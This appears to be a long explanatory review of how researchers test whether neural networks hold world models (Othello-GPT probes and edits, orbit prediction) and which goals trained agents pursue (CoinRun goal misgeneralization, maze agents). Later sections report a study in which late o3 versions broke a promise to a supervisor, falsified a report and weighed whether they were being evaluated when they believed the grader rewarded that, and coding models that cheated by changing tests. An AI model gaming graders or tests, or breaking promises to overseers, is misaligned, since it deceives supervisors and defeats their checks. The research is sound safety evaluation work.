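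Liu and colleagues began with the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which bins were close together. In its representation, a circular orbit became a blurred cloud, which would make it hard to calculate the distance in Newton's law.

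Using fewer bins helped, and so did giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But with ordinary numbers, small errors grew quickly as the network predicted each position from earlier ones, and the predicted planets flew off or fell into the sun. Liu and colleagues corrected this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to handle slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted orbits more accurately than the networks that used bins.

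Even so, the network still fitted ellipses. What changed this was the context length, the number of past positions it could use. For a short time step Δ, Newton's laws give approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ²

Acceleration is force divided by mass, so a network given only two positions needs something equivalent to the force to predict the next one. With a context of two positions, a probe could read the force from the network's activity with an R² of about 0.999, but the shape of the ellipse with an R² of only about 0.9. With a context of 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse.

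The long-context network also predicted distant positions more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points averages out errors. It had therefore found the better method for its training task. The ellipse is a real regularity in the data, so the network had found structure even though it hadn't learned forces. Newton's law is the better world model only for tasks where the two give different predictions. For example, if a planet received a sudden push halfway through a sequence, a network that fitted one ellipse to the whole history should mispredict the planet's later positions, while one that used the latest positions and the force should not.

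Liu and colleagues do not refute the 2025 result. They judged their networks by what a probe could decode from them, whereas Vafa and colleagues trained theirs further on forces. Liu's task was also easier because every planet orbited a sun of the same mass, so the gravitational pull depended only on the planet's position and the network never had to infer a mass. The experiments show that a transformer can represent the force under these conditions, but not that it can use that representation in a new task.

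### What capable agents must have learned

A network that only predicts sequences can often do well without a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent cannot reach a sufficiently wide range of goals without one. The paper defines a world model as a set of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

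The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, and some route from every state to every other. The agent sees the state fully and does not choose at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and either-or combinations of such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate each probability P with an error of at most

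√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n is 101 and about 0.024 when n is 1,001. This bound shrinks as the agent's goals get longer or its success rate rises.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between alternatives. Suppose that a door opens with probability 0.3 when a robot pushes it. Before pushing the door 100 times, the robot presses one of two buttons. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it presses the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The right button gives the better chance of success when k is 29 or less, and the left button does when k is 30 or more. By varying k and watching where the robot switches buttons, an observer learns that the probability is about 0.3. An imperfect robot may switch at a slightly lower or higher k, so the estimate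 has some error.

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be optimal even when we can't infer anything about the probabilities from its choices. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered more accurate probabilities from agents that could handle longer goals. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem.

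Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents that choose at random and to agents that cannot fully observe the state, provided δ is below 1/2. Cifuentes notes that the result holds even if all states look identical to the agent. This is because the goals in the proof refer to the true states, and an agent can achieve them by moving at random without noticing. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely when it makes its first choice. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

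The theorem's assumption can also be very demanding. On a street map, every turn leads to one place, so a deterministic agent either always reaches a given goal or never does. To satisfy the assumption for any δ below 1, it must reach every reachable goal. The theorem then implies that a perfect navigator's choices encode a perfect map, which is unsurprising. The theorem does not apply to the taxi networks, because they sometimes failed even without detours.

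Only tests can establish whether a real AI system is competent enough for the theorem to apply, and an experimenter can try only a small fraction of the possible goals. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem concerns what an agent's choices encode. It does not show that the agent uses a world model when it acts, for example to plan its next move.

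## Test for a world model from the inside

An experimenter can only infer how a finch stores a string, or which kind of memory a person uses, from responses and their timing, but can examine a neural network directly. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate everything that happens inside a network, which nobody can do with a brain. They can record every number the network computes, change some partway through and let it finish. They can also run the same measurements on an untrained copy.

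The best-known case is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Emergent World Representations*. Vafa and colleagues later tested two versions of it by examining their outputs.

### A network trained on move lists

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the center. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color. A list of moves therefore shows directly which squares are occupied, but finding the discs' current colors requires working out every capture.

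Othello-GPT receives only lists of moves. Each of the 60 playable squares appears as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that B4 is next to C4. The network has eight layers, and each layer represents a move with 512 numbers. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games. The network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time in the first version, 5.17% in the second, and 93.29% in an untrained network.

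To check for memorization, they removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new network. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it had not just memorized whole games, although it could have learned patterns that recur across openings.

### Train a probe, then compare

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty from the 512 numbers that make up one layer's activity. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of these numbers for each possible answer and chooses the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer and can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. The table shows the percentage of squares each probe got wrong at its best layer.

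| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time, and even the probes of the untrained network do better than that, because random weights preserve some information about which moves occurred and so which squares are occupied. The untrained network is therefore the better baseline. The linear probes barely improved on it. The nonlinear probe improved on it a great deal for the network trained on random games. For the championship network, the nonlinear probe still misclassified about six squares per board, and that network also failed Vafa and colleagues' compression test.

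### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network represented the board linearly. Their linear probe classified discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and it got 99.6% of squares right at the best layer. Li and colleagues had concluded that the representation was nonlinear because they had used the wrong labels for their probes.

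The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc is black when m and t are equal. Suppose a linear probe outputs "black" whenever am + bt + c is positive. The sum must be positive when m = t = 1 and when m = t = −1, and adding those two conditions gives c > 0. It must be negative when m and t differ, and adding those two conditions gives c < 0. No weights can satisfy both, so even if a network stores m and t perfectly, the disc's color will look almost unreadable to a linear probe.

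A nonlinear probe can combine m and t itself, so some of the success of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe probably came from the probe's own computation.

Nanda and colleagues' probe of an untrained network was a less useful baseline than Li and colleagues'. It got only 34% to 37% of squares right, but a properly trained probe should get at least 61.8%, the score from always guessing the most common state for each square and move number.

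### What a successful probe leaves open

A sufficiently powerful probe could learn to work out the board from a record of the moves alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about the original nonlinear probes and says the linear result resolves it.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure the problem. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the task only by memorizing each word's label. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

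| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large nonlinear one can also learn nearly any labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that when selectivity is low, one can't tell whether a probe has found the relevant structure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a high score on random labels need not come from the probe alone. The network's activity may make individual words easy to identify.

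This control task would not work well for Othello, because even a linear probe with 512 inputs could probably learn a random label for each of the 60 moves in the vocabulary. A more informative baseline measures how much of the board one can predict without working out any captures. Garg (2026) calculated this in *How High Is 0.6?* by training predictors on which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago. These predictors got 80% of squares right when discs were labeled black or white, and 81% when they were labeled mine or yours.

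Garg then calculated how much of the remaining gap a probe of the network closed:

share of the gap = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) ÷ (1 − baseline accuracy)

The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network keeps track of captures. The linear probe for mine and yours scored 99% and closed 92% of the gap. A nonlinear probe for black and white closed only 45%, but Garg trained it on much less data than Li and colleagues used. Their accuracy of 98.3% would close roughly 90% of the gap by the same formula.

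This baseline makes it hard to explain the mine-and-yours result by disc placement alone. But no probe score can show that information present in a network affects its output.

### Edit the represented board

Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's activity to see whether its predictions would change too. Suppose a line contains an empty square, then one of the opponent's discs, then one of the player's own, so the player can move to the empty square. If an edit changes the middle disc to the player's color in the network's representation of the board, that move is no longer legal along this line, and a network that uses this representation should stop predicting it.

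The edit took four steps:

1. Give the network a partial game and choose one square to change.
2. At the fourth layer, adjust the activity for the latest move in small steps until the probe reports the new board.
3. Repeat this at each later layer, because these layers also use unedited activity from earlier moves and can partly restore the old board.
4. Compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board.

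Li and colleagues took the network's N most probable moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the new board, and counted the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without an edit. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so an imperfect list counts as at least two errors, which means at least 94% of the lists must have been perfect.

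Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach. Errors averaged 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. The network can't have memorized the right moves for these whole boards, because they never occurred in training, but each line on them could still have been familiar.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit. They added a multiple of the linear probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activity at every layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

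These edits are much stronger evidence than the probes because they test whether behavior changes in a specific way. If the probe had been reading information that the network did not use, changing that information should not have produced the right new moves. Damage to the network would have disrupted its predictions, but it would have been very unlikely to make them fit a different board.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits show that the network learned a representation of the board and uses it in prediction. It discusses the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who cited the Othello work in 2023 to argue that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. Calling the representation a world model does not by itself justify the claim about understanding, unless "understanding" means only that the network uses such a representation.

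### Comparing networks and detecting illegal moves

Two later studies looked for evidence of an internal board without editing it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. Yuan and Søgaard then learned a mapping from one model's internal activity to another's and found that the mapped representations were very similar. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes and edits.

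The similarity shows that different models learned much the same thing, but not what they learned. Models that had all learned the same local patterns might also align well. The edits are more informative on this point because they connect particular activity to particular squares.

Yuan and Søgaard also had the models generate two moves in a row. After training on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% for one move, but the rates were 2.8% to 6.2% for two. For championship games, they were 3.3% to 13.7% for one move and 21.9% to 37.2% for two. Yuan and Søgaard connect this weakness to strategy and planning, but the test only required legal moves. A model that updated its board accurately after its own first move should have made about as few errors on the second.

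In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) examined what happens inside Othello-GPT when a game includes illegal moves. They distinguished moves to occupied squares, moves to empty squares that trap no discs, and moves legal only for the other player. The total probability the network gave to illegal moves rose during the game but stayed at about 7% or less. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the network's top choice.

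Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and the three kinds of violation from one another. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labeled examples. It measures how much the network's activity changes from one move to the next, because these changes tend to shrink after a violation. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector gave the illegal one the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

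A network trained to predict legal moves should respond differently to a move it assigned a very low probability, whether or not it represents the board internally. The detector is therefore weak evidence about how the network applies the rules. Cao and colleagues did not edit the network's activity, and they leave causal tests to later work.

### The case for many local rules

The edits show that the network uses its representation of the board, but they don't show how it computes that representation. Nanda and colleagues note that Othello-GPT can't update the board after every move, as a person would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It has to work out much of the board in parallel.

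Jennifer Lin's team argued in 2024 that OthelloGPT computes the board state with a large collection of rules of thumb. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron (a unit that computes a single number) that follows one such rule. If the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron responds and shifts the represented state of B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours".

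This rule is often right, because A4 may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4. But it doesn't check who owned those discs or whether one of the opponent's discs closed the line. If A4 captured discs only in other directions, nothing on this line should change, and other parts of the network have to correct the mistake.

Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than it identified the complete board, and this became more common toward the end. When the board is nearly full, most empty squares may be legal, so simpler cues can be enough to find the legal moves. But edits in the second half still worked, averaging 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. The network therefore seems to use both shortcuts and the board.

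Singh and colleagues tried to describe the network's neurons as readable rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicted its activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs that move had flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%).

They then replaced the neurons that the trees described well with the trees' outputs, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed these neurons instead, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees had evidently captured most of what these neurons contributed.

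Singh and colleagues ran a more targeted test using two patterns of discs that each made the same move legal. They removed only the neurons whose rules matched the first pattern. The table shows how often this reduced the move's probability below a given share of its original value, for the 48 playable squares outside the central 16.

| Probability fell below | First pattern present | Only second pattern present |
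|---|---|---|
| 10% of original | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| 5% of original | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 1% of original | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons' effects were therefore fairly specific to their rules. But even with the first pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two-thirds of cases, so other parts of the network must also have supported it. Trees with only four questions miss longer rules. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Maar that found mechanisms that pass changes of ownership from move to move. Those mechanisms do not fit the description of local rules.

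### Whether a board and local rules exclude each other

The two accounts are compatible because one describes what the network represents and the other describes how it computes and uses that representation. The neuron for A4 helps to build the represented board. Many of Singh and colleagues' rules use the board's contents to decide which moves are legal, and their trees worked about as well with the board that probes read from the network as with the true board. A program written to run in parallel would also consist of many small checks, so finding such checks doesn't show that the network learned each one separately.

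Freeborn (2026) proposes a similar compromise in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, with Othello as one example. Freeborn argues that networks often have internal models that track real regularities, but that these models are made of fragments that are reliable only locally. Freeborn calls this fractured understanding.

There is also evidence that one board representation can serve different rules. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on mixtures of ordinary Othello and altered versions, including one in which a capture flips only the two outermost trapped discs. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of the board in an altered game almost as well as a probe trained on that game. The network had apparently learned a common format for the board, but the result doesn't show whether it learned captures in general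 or one line at a time.

### An experiment that could separate them

Captures work the same way along every line, so a general procedure should extend to a line where the training data never included the effects of a capture, while separately learned rules should not. An experimenter could choose one kind of capture, such as A4 trapping discs on the line through B4, C4 and D4, and cut off every training game immediately after it happens. The network would still learn that the move is legal, but its training data would never include the moves that follow. If these games were deleted instead, the network might learn that the move is illegal.

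The test would give the network games that include this capture and have it predict the next move. The positions that distinguish a general procedure from local rules are those where flipping the trapped discs changes which moves are legal. There, a network using a general procedure would predict moves that are legal on the flipped board, while one using local rules would predict moves that are legal if those discs stay unflipped. A probe trained on other positions should decode the same board that the predictions fit.

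The training games should still include captures of the same discs by other moves, so that the network can learn that the squares form a line. A comparison network should train on games cut off after other captures, to check whether shorter games alone cause the failure. The experimenter could also withhold more lines from each successive network to see when captures stop transferring.

In a second version of the test, the experimenter could take a network that already plays ordinary Othello and train it further on altered games, in which a capture flips only the two outermost discs. These games would end whenever a player trapped three or more discs on certain lines, so the network would never see how the new rule differs from the old one there. If it applied the new rule on those lines anyway, it would probably have a shared procedure for captures. If it kept the old rule there, it would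 have learned at least some lines separately, even though one could read and edit its internal board.

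## Test which goal a system pursues

A system can represent its surroundings accurately and still pursue a goal its designers never intended. Designers often train such systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn reward. If the intended goal and a proxy goal earn the same reward throughout training, the reward can't determine which one the system learns. Like a claim about grammars, a claim about goals therefore needs a test that separates the two possibilities, in this case using environments where the two goals require different actions.

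### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns reward, but because of where it is, an agent that tries to reach the coin and one that just tries to go right do equally well.

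*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

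In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% achieved by a crude program that just ran and jumped to the right, since a character that runs right will hit many coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent they had trained further to seek the coin reached only 71.70%, so that figure is a better upper comparison than a perfect score.

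Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent touched the coin more often than this, so the coin may have had some influence on its behavior.

They also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it, and randomizing more levels helped further. The training coins don't have to cover every place where a test coin might be. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level went on to collect coins anywhere.

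### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

An agent that misses the coin may have a different goal, or the new levels may confuse it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) separates these possibilities with three scores: the true reward on levels where the two goals agree, and both the true reward and the proxy reward on levels where they differ. The proxy reward is what the agent would have earned if the proxy goal had been the intended one, and it is not used in training.

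| True reward, goals agree | True reward, goals differ | Proxy reward, goals differ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | low | intended goal |
| high | low | high | proxy goal |
| high | low | low | skills failed on the new levels, or some other goal |
| low | low | low | the agent never learned the task |

An agent looking for the intended target may pass the proxy target on its way, so the proxy reward needs a baseline. A suitable baseline is the proxy reward of an agent trained only on levels where the goals differ.

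Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in which a simulated mouse moves through a maze:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns reward for reaching the cheese, which usually lies in the top left corner. The proxy goal is to reach the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is useful. The discriminating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and the proxy goal is to collect keys even when there is nothing left to open.

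They varied the share of discriminating levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. With ordinary training, agents in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests followed the proxy goal until the share reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough. Below these thresholds, agents scored well on levels where the goals agreed, but on discriminating levels they earned low true reward and high proxy reward. This matches the table's pattern for a wrong goal. The thresholds also show that the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule.

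The evidence is weaker for Keys and Chests. The experimenters found it hard to define a proxy reward there, so they counted how many keys the mouse carried on average. A mouse that picked up keys by accident and was bad at finding chests would also carry many keys.

### Finding the levels that matter

A small share of discriminating levels can fail to correct an agent because ignoring them barely lowers its average reward. Suppose the maximum reward on a level is 1 and the goals differ on 1% of levels. An agent that always runs to the corner then averages at most 0.01 below the best possible reward. If training can stop at any agent within that margin, it may stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such an agent exists whenever the share of discriminating levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. The proof doesn't establish how likely training is to find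 it.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret:

regret = best possible reward on a level − the agent's reward on that level

An adversary, here a program that selects levels, searches for those where the agent's regret is highest. If the agent runs to an empty corner, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more of those levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese. In theory, if an agent's worst-case regret is within some small amount of the minimum, its true reward is within that same amount of the best possible on any mixture of levels. This assumes that the adversary can find the levels that distinguish the goals and that the designers can reward the intended goal correctly on them.

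In practice, the adversaries had to estimate regret and could search only some of the levels. One type stored high-regret levels, and a more advanced type also edited stored levels to make similar ones. When 1% of the levels in Cheese in the Corner were discriminating, ordinary training failed, but all versions of the adversary led agents to the cheese. The most advanced version, which also calculated the best possible reward exactly, was robust in all three games even at 0.001%. But when it had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Agents rarely earned a high reward there by chance, so the adversary underestimated how much reward they were missing.

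This kind of search is useful for testing as well as training, because the experimenter doesn't need to guess the proxy goal in advance. The adversary looks for any level where the agent falls short of the intended goal, and the experimenter can then examine what the agent did instead.

### Language models and their graders

Developers train many language models with a grader, an automated process that scores the model's answers. A model might learn to do what its users or developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both goals produce the same answers as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

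In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested which goal a model was pursuing by changing what it believed about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training.

To instill a belief, they trained a copy of the model on invented news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents. For example, the documents might describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer explicit loops. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. About 4,600 documents covered each side's preference. None showed a model acting on the preferences, which the copies could have imitated.

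Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, define the measure as follows:

grader gap = rate of a style when the grader wants it − rate of that style when the grader wants the opposite

If one copy used list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the other in 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. The documents have to give the grader and someone else conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it. In early trials with a single preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that the documents attributed to European Union law, reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law.

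The main experiment used three harmless choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This required 36 copies of each version of o3, which the researchers tested on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities, the gap changed little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents about preferences. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

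### Honesty and the grader's preference

Højmark and colleagues also tested a higher-stakes choice in a task where the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another learned the reverse. The table shows what four simple hypotheses predict and how often the earliest and latest versions of the model broke the promise.

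| | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the grader rewards | breaks promise | keeps promise |
| Does what the leadership wants | keeps promise | breaks promise |
| Always finishes the task | breaks promise | breaks promise |
| Always keeps promises | keeps promise | keeps promise |
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
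| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The late version is close to the first hypothesis and far from the other three. Its gap was 78 points, compared with 16 for the early version. A second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one late.

As a side effect, both kinds of training made the early version break its promise less often, perhaps because the documents contained so much text about honesty that promises became more prominent. The difference between the two copies is therefore better evidence than either copy's rate alone.

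### Checking the measure

A grader gap means little unless it is larger for models that favor the grader. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right authority each time. On the other three sets of tasks, it showed the version trained to please users slightly favoring the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and the measure did shift toward users compared with the original model. Still, a modest gap in the grader's favor is not reliable evidence of which authority a model favors overall.

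They also applied the measure to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat by changing the tests. On one style choice, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b developed the stronger tendency to cheat.

Models often recalled the documents when asked directly but failed to use them in a task. The researchers changed the training to make the beliefs from the documents come up more readily, but recall stayed low in some environments. A model that shows no gap may therefore have no tendency to favor the grader, or it may not have thought of the documents. The training could also have changed the models in ways nobody measured. Højmark and colleagues add that most of their tasks were short and that the trend comes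 from a single training run.

### Goals that nobody offered

A test that offers a choice between two goals can't reveal a third. The coin had always been next to the wall at the end of the level, so the CoinRun agent might have been heading for that wall rather than going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so those values would have been a poor guide to the agent's behavior.

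The o3 experiment compared four authorities, but a model might give more weight to something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. A model that tries to please a grader might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to prevent further training from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking, since both lead to the same behavior while the grader has power over the model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a focus on reward alone misses related motives that are at least as plausible. To separate such motives, an experimenter would need situations where they lead to different actions, such as one where the model believes the grader's score can no longer affect it.

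### Signs of a test

A CoinRun agent presumably doesn't know it is in an experiment, but a language model may work this out. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap. One model's answer looked like loyalty to users, but it said it should side with them because graders would reward that. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often.

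Training the belief into the models avoids putting an obvious clue in the prompt. The researchers searched the models' responses and found no clear case of a model suspecting that its belief was artificial, but they warn that more capable models might notice. The task itself can still look like a test. In one example, the late version considered whether its honesty was being evaluated, decided that the grader was probably just running tests on the code, and broke its promise. This fits reward-seeking, but it also means the result may not predict what the model would do if it thought nobody was grading it.

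### Habits and goals

An agent that always runs right may have no goal and simply press the same button every time. To distinguish the two cases, Langosco and colleagues analyzed paths through a grid with a method that Laurent Orseau's team published in 2018. They calculated how probable each path would be for an agent heading for some square and for a "device" that chooses each move based only on what is directly in front of it. Paths that led to the goal's old location after the goal had moved were millions of times more probable for a goal-seeking agent than for a device. The device explanation fit slightly better for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route.

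The experimenters generated these paths themselves, so the test shows that the calculation works but doesn't show that a trained network has goals. The test also rules out only very simple habits, because an agent that had memorized one move for every square could produce the same direct paths as one heading for a goal.

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behavior by changing the value of an action's outcome. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) explains that habits respond little to such changes, whereas goal-directed behavior depends on the outcome's value. The o3 experiment comes close to such a test. The late version broke its promise about as often before it received any documents as after it learned from them that the grader rewards completion. When it learned instead that the grader rewards honesty, the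 rate fell to 9%, although the documents demonstrated no new behavior. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would not have changed so much.

Everitt and colleagues themselves measure something different, which is how fully a model uses its abilities toward a goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual score − score from random actions) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − score from random actions)

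In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers estimated its abilities by having it measure single blocks. Suppose random towers averaged 15 cm and full use of these abilities would give 18 cm. If the model's towers averaged 17 cm, its goal-directedness would be 2/3, because it achieved 2 cm of the possible 3 cm gain. Most of the models scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task. All of the models are old by late 2026 standards.

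This score helps separate a lack of ability from a failure to use it. An experimenter could calculate it for both the intended goal and the proxy goal on levels where the two goals differ, which would improve on the raw rewards in the three-score check. But the score doesn't rule out habit. Everitt and colleagues note that a model may take many measurements only because it is stuck repeating its last output.

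Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for habits more directly by putting useless objects in a maze. They told gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When they removed the door, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its inefficient moves were toward the key. The model was evidently pursuing the goal square, but it also tended to approach keys it didn't need.

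They also rotated and mirrored mazes and found no significant change in performance. This is weaker evidence against habits than it seems. If the goal was on the left as often as on the right, a preference for moving right would help in some mazes and hurt equally in their mirror images, so average performance would not change.

Arghal and colleagues then used probes to read a rough map from the network's activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. An agent that goes straight to the wrong square may have the wrong goal, or it may have the right goal and be mistaken about where the goal square is. A map like this can help tell these two cases apart, which rewards alone can't do.

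## Controls for a passed test, and what a failed test shows

A learner can pass a test without having learned the structure from its training. Control groups and repeated training help an experimenter check whether the training produced the pass. A learner can also fail despite having learned the structure. To check for this, the experimenter can change parts of the task unrelated to the structure, such as its length or the form of the answer, and see whether the learner still fails.

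### Learners without the training

Untrained people can sort strings above chance, which is why Redington and Chater complained that few transfer experiments had included an untrained group. But an untrained group also lacks the trained group's practice with the letters and the procedure, so Perruchet and Pacteau had their control groups study scrambled strings.

Another solution is to train half the people on one grammar and half on another, then have everyone sort the same mixture of strings from both. If each group prefers strings from its own grammar, the preference must come from training, although it may still depend only on fragments.

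For a small network, the control can be a copy with random starting weights, as in the Othello experiments. A language model with random weights would only produce gibberish, so a more useful control is one given all the usual training except the part thought to matter.

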